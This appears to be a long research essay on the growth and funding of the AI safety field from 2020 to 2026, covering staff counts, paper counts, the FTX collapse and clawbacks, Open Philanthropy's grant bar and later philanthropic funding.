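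Conference records give an idea of how many academics the count leaves out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all on safety. Most had written only one such paper, but 1,233 had written at least two, about twice the number of technical staff McAleese found. Not all of them work on safety full-time, and Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly enough to include general work on making AI systems robust. But a thousand academics who each spent a fifth of their week on safety would add 200 FTE.

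China is probably the largest geographical gap. Yang's group is the only Chinese entry in the technical list, with 10 of the 604 active staff, or less than 2 per cent. By contrast, 12 per cent of the safety-related articles in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* had authors at Chinese organisations. The percentages are not directly comparable because ETO, a data project at CSET, uses a very broad definition of safety. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so its figure for China may be too low.

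A list drawn up in 2025 will also tend to miss organisations that had closed by then, and the non-technical list gives no closing dates. Encultured AI, which had two researchers in the 2022 count, and Ought, a Future Fund grantee, are both missing from the 2025 list. Leaving out closed organisations makes the field look more stable than it was and may hide some of the groups that the boom created.

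In other places the count is too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge has 25 non-technical staff in the 2025 list, up from four in 2022, but one of its researchers said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The list also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study the social effects of AI much more than catastrophic risk. Including such organisations probably explains much of the fivefold rise in non-technical work. Organisations that started before 2020 have 212 staff in the 2025 list, more than twice McAleese's total for all non-technical work in 2022. Some of the growth was surely real, though, because the number of Google Scholar profiles labelled "AI governance" rose from 45 to over 300 in the same three years.

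For technical work, undercounting is likely to be the larger error. Another reader noticed that McAleese had repeatedly revised estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the latest figure might need to rise by 50 to 100 per cent, to about 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. However, part of the past revision came from the switch to constant staff numbers, which does not affect the current year's figure.

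Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number for AI companies and concluded that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. McAleese's 2025 figures for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta are lower still, and total 90 technical staff.

### Research papers as a check

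Counts of research papers can measure growth without relying on staff pages. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, but the yearly counts are useful here too.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
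| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of papers grew almost fivefold from 2020 to 2023 and then eightfold in the next two years. Growth accelerated most between 2023 and 2024, after the boom had ended. The time research takes to reach a conference cannot account for most of the increase, because the number of people at safety organisations grew far more slowly. It might account for some, since a person hired in 2022 might first appear in the 2023 or 2024 figures.

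Most of the later safety papers had no identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. At three of the largest machine learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link. By 2026, 150 of 954 did.

Silva counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) make up 72 per cent of the papers. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming, keeping control of untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Companies have commercial reasons to work on several of the larger topics, so the growth in papers overstates the growth in research aimed at preventing catastrophes. The count also leaves out work that never reached a conference, including much of what MIRI and independent researchers produced. The classification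 is imperfect too. A second language model agreed with the first on 85 per cent of papers about whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count.

Writing outside the conferences grew earlier. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counted articles on the Alignment Forum and a preprint server, and found that the number rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. The Forum opened in 2018, so part of the increase came from people having a new place to post.

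Under a broad definition of AI safety, publishing showed no special acceleration during the boom. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that the yearly number of articles grew by 315 per cent from 2017 to 2022, and its later update found growth of 312 per cent from 2018 to 2023. Both work out at about 33 per cent a year. Safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research in each period, so it grew roughly in line with AI research as a whole. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also found publications rising from 2016 and attributed this partly to the development and spread of deep learning.

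### Money, GPT-3, ChatGPT and governments

According to McAleese, the number of technical organisations began growing faster around 2020, and the number of non-technical ones around 2023. The founding years suggest that the change for technical organisations came in 2021, since only three started in 2020 and one of those was not really new.

ChatGPT came too late to explain this first acceleration, because nearly all of the 26 new technical groups had started before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes even later, in the autumn of 2023. The new money and GPT-3 are the main sudden changes that could explain the acceleration, alongside the steady growth of AI research.

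In June 2020, OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text and attempt many tasks from a few examples. The model made advanced AI seem closer and directly influenced some of the new groups. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to create GPT-3, and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, later started Conjecture.

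The types of group that started are better evidence for the effect of money. Non-profits, programmes and individuals increased from 3 to 16 between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, while university laboratories and companies both roughly doubled. GPT-3 alone would not obviously explain why the groups that depend most on donations grew fastest. However, three is a very small starting number, and including groups that the count missed, such as Ought, would make the increase look less dramatic.

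The effect of the later fall in funding is less clear. The four main funders' grants dropped by almost a third in 2023, and the number of new technical groups fell from 14 to 10, or from 16 to 9 with the corrected dates. Even the larger drop would happen by chance about one time in nine if the underlying rate had not changed. In 2024, 15 technical groups started, although the four funders' grants had hardly risen. By then, founders had other sources of money. Goodfire, the largest of that year's new groups with 29 staff, is a company backed by venture capital.

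The timing of non-technical growth fits ChatGPT's release and government action much better than it fits the funding boom. The British institute, the European Union's AI Office and the American institute employed 85 of the 195 non-technical staff at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The British institute also had 50 technical staff, more than any other group in McAleese's technical list. Taxpayers funded these jobs. Donors may have helped indirectly by paying for earlier policy research and training, but founding dates cannot show whether governments would have acted without that support.

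Founding dates also don't show how the money changed existing organisations. Open Philanthropy's largest policy grants of 2021 went to CSET, which had opened in 2019. Those grants could pay for dozens of jobs without adding an organisation to the table.

Timing alone cannot separate the effect of funding on the technical groups of 2021 and 2022 from the effect of GPT-3, because the two arrived within about a year of each other and often worked together. GPT-3 gave people a reason to start a group, and grants or investment let them hire. The importance of each also varied by group. EleutherAI had no paid staff when it began, while Redwood could not have employed 38 people in 2022 without its donors.

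## The contraction after November 2022 and the later recovery

Of the 26 technical groups that started between 2020 and 2022, 23 were less than two years old when FTX failed. Some of them, including Redwood, were still waiting for money from the FTX Future Fund.

### The collapse

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on the financial ties between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. On 10 November Bankman-Fried apologised and told American customers that FTX's US exchange was "100% liquid", according to Fortune (2022). The next day the US exchange filed for bankruptcy along with the rest of the group, and he resigned.

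The Future Fund's staff had quit a day earlier (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, MacAskill and their three colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and doubted the legitimacy of the business that had funded the grants. They expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees.

Researchers whom the fund had promised a year's salary, but not yet paid, lost that income at once, while those who had received their grants might have to return money they may have already spent. MalaysiaNow's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* describes both problems among academics. There seems to be no public total for the AI grants that the fund promised but never paid, so it is unclear how much of McAleese's $32 million reached researchers.

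Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. It offered to consider applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse who worked in its focus areas, but it judged them alongside its other applications and guaranteed nothing. Some people in effective altruism wanted it to do more. They argued that the Future Fund's staff had already vetted these projects and that the researchers and ideas were as good as before, so extra money would now do unusually large amounts of good. Others replied that FTX's approval did not make a project worth funding, and suggested paying people for about three months while they found other work.

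### How an estate can reclaim a donation

A bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover money that the company gave away before it failed. The main legal basis for these clawbacks is section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which covers the two years before the bankruptcy. The estate must prove either that the company meant to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received too little in return. The second test puts charities at risk because a donor gets nothing back that could help pay creditors. A 1998 law protects many ordinary donations by individuals, but not donations by companies.

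The Future Fund had opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so every grant it made fell within the two-year period. The estate also had two years after the filing to sue. That deadline probably explains why it brought more than thirty cases within a few days in November 2024, several of them against non-profits and political committees, as the writer Molly White noted.

In practice, people with small grants were fairly safe from being sued. The estate acknowledged in one court filing that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth. If a senior bankruptcy lawyer charges $2,000 an hour, a student's summer grant of $3,000 to $20,000 would pay for 1.5 to 10 hours of work.

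### What the larger grantees repaid

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had one of the easier decisions because it had spent little of the $1.25 million it received in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. It added that it might change its mind if customers unexpectedly got everything back. Fortune (2024) reported that FTX won court approval in October 2024 to repay its customers in full, but ARC still returned the grant that year, less its legal and administrative costs.

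ARC could afford this. In the month FTX failed, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of exactly $1.25 million over two years. Open Philanthropy described it as a continuation of earlier support, but the amount and the date suggest it was a replacement. ARC pointed out that the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

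The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, relied much more on FTX. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that CAIS received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Cause IQ lists its total income that year as $6.66 million, so FTX provided almost all of it. The payments came between May and September, and the estate asked for a subpoena after CAIS declined to account for them voluntarily, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. It is not publicly clear whether CAIS repaid any of the money.

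Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. It paid back everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that the American charity had agreed to return more than $22.5 million. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission report quoted by Oliver Habryka. The two sums total about $26.8 million.

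In return, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million of gifts from 2018 and 2019. These gifts were much harder to recover because they fell outside the two-year period and it would have been difficult to prove that Alameda was insolvent that early. Effective Ventures did not use new donations for the settlement. It decided to split up and gave its projects one to two years to become independent organisations.

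Lightcone Infrastructure, which fought its case, had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time of FTX's bankruptcy. FTX had also put down a $1 million deposit on a property for it. The FTX estate refused Lightcone's offer of less than $1 million. On 13 May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and its legal host, the Center for Applied Rationality, for fraudulent transfer, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

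The host organisation asked the court in July to dismiss the claim, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). According to Bloomberg Law, it argued that the money had never been part of FTX's bankrupt estate. The two sides then settled, and Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15 per cent on lawyers.

Tallinn helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on his future giving. He expects to pay only half of any grant that his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. Some of the field's later donations therefore went to FTX's creditors.

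The repayments mattered far more to the charities than to the creditors. Even the $26.8 million from Effective Ventures was less than 0.2% of the $14.7 billion or more that the estate planned to distribute. Creditors still had a strong claim to the money, because FTX's customers had got nothing for it, while the charities had at least been able to do some work with it. But a group that had spent its grant in good faith had to find the repayment from other funds, which could mean cutting work unrelated to FTX.

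Some recipients had heard worrying things about Bankman-Fried before the collapse. In the online discussion of the resignation letter, former Alameda employees recalled that many staff had left in 2018, unhappy with his management, the risks he took and the company's poor control of its money. Habryka had heard that he was dishonest and vindictive and had warned colleagues about him. Lightcone took the grants anyway, partly because Habryka thought this left better donors with more money for other projects. He said nobody he had talked to expected large-scale fraud. Effective Ventures later hired a law firm to investigate, which found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the crime.

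Some disputes continue. In January 2026 the trust that collects money for FTX's creditors lost a case against a former employee who had directed $650,000 of bonus pay to a charity linked to effective altruism. The trust appealed, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new bar

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022, including those for AI. It expected to be able to fund a smaller proportion of the proposals it saw, because FTX's grantees now needed another funder, the fall in Meta and other shares had reduced its own capital, and the number of people asking for longtermist money was growing anyway. It kept paying existing commitments and made some urgent grants, particularly small ones.

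The pause lasted until about the end of December. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how Open Philanthropy had chosen its new funding bar:

1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months. If staff could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose ranked higher. Karnofsky merged the lists and added some grants by FTX's funders.
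2. Staff ranked parts of some grants separately, because a project's first $1 million may do much more good than its second.
3. They calculated how much they could spend each year if their longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. For this they assumed that longtermist work would get 30 to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money. It had received about 30 per cent up to then.
4. They divided the ranking into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
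5. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or above. They would fund tier 5 only on certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate and did not imply support for many years.

About 40 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy had granted over those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70 per cent for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 per cent of the money would still be granted. He concluded that better uses were now competing for the same money, not that the other 45 per cent had gone to bad grants.

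The budget in step 3 comes from a standard formula. If capital earns a return of *r* a year after inflation and has to last *n* years, the donor can spend this fraction of the initial capital every year:

annual spending ÷ initial capital = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Karnofsky assumed a 5 per cent return. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.377), or 8.0 per cent, over 20 years and 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.087), or 5.5 per cent, over 50 years, which matches his figures. A donor who starts with $100 and spends $8 at the end of each year has $97 left after the first year and about 80 cents after the twentieth.

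The donor can spend almost 50 per cent more each year over 20 years than over 50, so Karnofsky understated the difference when he described it as not huge. The amounts also depend on the assumed return. At 3 per cent, the donor can spend only 6.7 per cent a year over 20 years, or 3.9 per cent over 50.

In theory, a funder should estimate how much good per dollar the least valuable grant it will ever make would do, and fund everything better than that, rather than start from a budget. Karnofsky agreed in principle, but he had seen no attempt whose recommendations he trusted more than informal judgement. He called the exercise "very messy" and expected to improve on it.

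Open Philanthropy defined the bar by comparison with particular past grants but did not publish the ranking, so applicants could not see where the bar was. One reader who helped to start new charities complained that GiveWell was much clearer about its standards, and that people were reluctant to found longtermist organisations without knowing what the main funder would support. Others worried that a public list would label whole organisations as second-rate because of one grant. Several grantees, including Lightcone, offered to let their own tiers be published. Some readers suggested telling each grantee its tier privately, which would have avoided most of the embarrassment.

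### Why a higher bar did not have to mean less spending

A funder can become more selective and still spend as much as before if it receives more good applications. Suppose it made $100 million of grants last year, and only $55 million of them would meet its new standard. If another donor stops giving, and $45 million of that donor's projects meet the standard, the funder can still spend $100 million, but almost half of the money will go to new recipients.

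Open Philanthropy also had room to spend more. Karnofsky calculated that it could roughly double its longtermist spending before it was on course to use up the capital in 20 years. If that limit was 8 per cent a year, it was spending about 4 per cent, even after its assets had fallen by almost half. He expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years.

He was wrong at first about AI safety funding. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell by more than a third in 2023 and were still below their 2022 level in 2024, though large multi-year grants can distort these totals. A shortage of staff explains the fall better than a shortage of capital, since Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million in 2023.

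### The shortages of 2023

Ajeya Cotra reported in September 2023 that all of Open Philanthropy's AI teams were understaffed and that she was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety. The wider catastrophic risks department was trying to fill 16 posts. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, therefore could not give its money away quickly, at a time when smaller funders had applicants they could not afford to support.

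*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) collected reports of these shortages that autumn. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to fall short by about $450,000 a month over the next six months, or $2.7 million in all. The monthly shortfall was about three fifths of what the fund had been granting each month in 2022 and early 2023. A sister fund for effective altruist organisations expected a gap of $550,000 a month.

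Part of the problem came from an attempt to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the two funds directly and instead offered to match other donors' gifts, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Asya Bergal, who worked for Open Philanthropy, was also stepping down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund. The change made the fund more independent, but it came when other donations were hard to find.

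Five new grantmakers started in 2023. Two funded longtermist work generally, two funded only AI projects, and the fifth, Meta Charity Funders, supported effective altruist organisations across all causes. Four of the five had a combined total of less than $10 million to give, and some of that would probably have reached the field anyway.

Demand for funding far exceeded the money available. Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn partly funded, received about 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network about 500. Many people probably applied to both, and some of the projects were weak, so these numbers do not measure the shortage directly. The grantmakers' own accounts are better evidence. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had heard for years that they lacked good projects, but by July 2023 he was hearing that they lacked money.

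Funding recovered more slowly than forecast. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, knew of roughly $20 million to $100 million in extra donations that might reach AI safety in 2024. Even including newer sources, grants in 2024 came to slightly less than the four main funders alone had given in 2022.

Some groups also lost access to money from Good Ventures, which stopped funding several kinds of work, including any work to build the "rationality" community around LessWrong. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in late 2024 that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In that funding round, they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as the bar for other groups. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million and gave more than $19 million, but still could not fill all the gaps. After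 reading this assessment, one person decided to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares and donate the money.

### Which groups survived

The Future Fund was the most important boom-era organisation to close. Most of the research groups on McAleese's 2025 list kept operating after it closed, though the list probably omits some groups that shut down.

CAIS grew despite losing FTX, which had been almost its only source of income. Good Ventures gave it $9.2 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. That was about 1.4 times what FTX had paid. Its revenue in 2024 was $10.2 million, according to Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

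METR, which began inside the Alignment Research Center, took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR AI, took in $24.3 million and spent $8.6 million that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. Some of this income may be grants meant to cover several years, so the surplus does not show that either group could have expanded rapidly.

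Redwood's spending fell by more than three quarters between 2022 and 2024, partly because Constellation had become independent. Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million. During the boom, Lightcone had bought a hotel property in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference centre, Lighthaven. FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively.

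Lighthaven earned more from events than Lightcone had expected, but at the end of 2024 Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next year. A year later it was still looking for about $2 million (Habryka, 2025, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*). The difference between CAIS and Lightcone had more to do with whether Good Ventures would replace their FTX funding than with how much FTX had given them.

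### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, funding rose well above its 2022 level. The table gives mid-2026 estimates of the main funders' AI safety grants. Figures marked "expected" are projections.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors whom it advises |
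| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Its own investments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Manifund and BlueDot Impact | 6 | 10 | Various donors |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 | |

The figure for Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, comes from 226 grants in its public database. It is more than six times McAleese's $64 million for 2024, but the two counts differ. The newer one includes every public grant from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, and excludes grants that have not been made public. Coefficient gave away about $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so AI accounted for roughly 40 per cent, up from 11 per cent in 2022. It now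 has about 70 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, which should ease the staff shortage that Cotra described.

The 2026 projections are much less certain. Longview's website showed that its total had grown by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the estimate doubles this, which could be misleading if the growth included one unusually large donation. The OpenAI Foundation has announced about $130 million in grants and plans to give $1 billion to all causes. Its programme for "AI resilience" includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of the $250 million would count as AI safety. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another.

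The recovery has not reached every funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many newcomers during the boom, was in a transitional period in mid-2026 and warned applicants of delays. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, may take over part of its role. It uses the same S-process as Tallinn's fund, and Habryka plans four funding rounds a year.

### Whether the field still depends on a few fortunes

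Coefficient Giving would provide about 56 per cent of the expected total for 2026, down from 74 per cent in 2025. The 2026 share would be slightly below the 62 per cent of the four main funders' grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2022. The field has more large funders than it had in 2022, but no other donor could yet replace Moskovitz and Tuna if they stopped giving.

MIRI's fundraiser of December 2025, for example, was the largest in its history, and 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new. The fundraiser and the two large gifts that followed raised about $16.3 million and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz gave 61 per cent of that total, almost exactly the share of its budget that MIRI had expected from Open Philanthropy in 2020.

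The fortunes funding the field have changed more in kind than in number. In 2021 the field depended on Facebook shares and cryptocurrency, and it now depends increasingly on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, invested in Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, as Tallinn did.

Anthropic's founders could become larger donors than any of these. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's stock market filing. At the $2 trillion valuation that The Economist used, each 1 per cent of the company that the founders own adds $16 billion to the pledge, about what Todd counted for the whole FTX team in 2021. This is committed capital, and the pledge does not reserve any of it for AI safety.

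A crash in AI shares would now hurt several of the field's main donors at once, as the fall in technology shares and cryptocurrency did in 2022. These donors may also be less willing to fund work that threatens AI companies' profits. But Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, made his gift to MIRI while it was campaigning for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.
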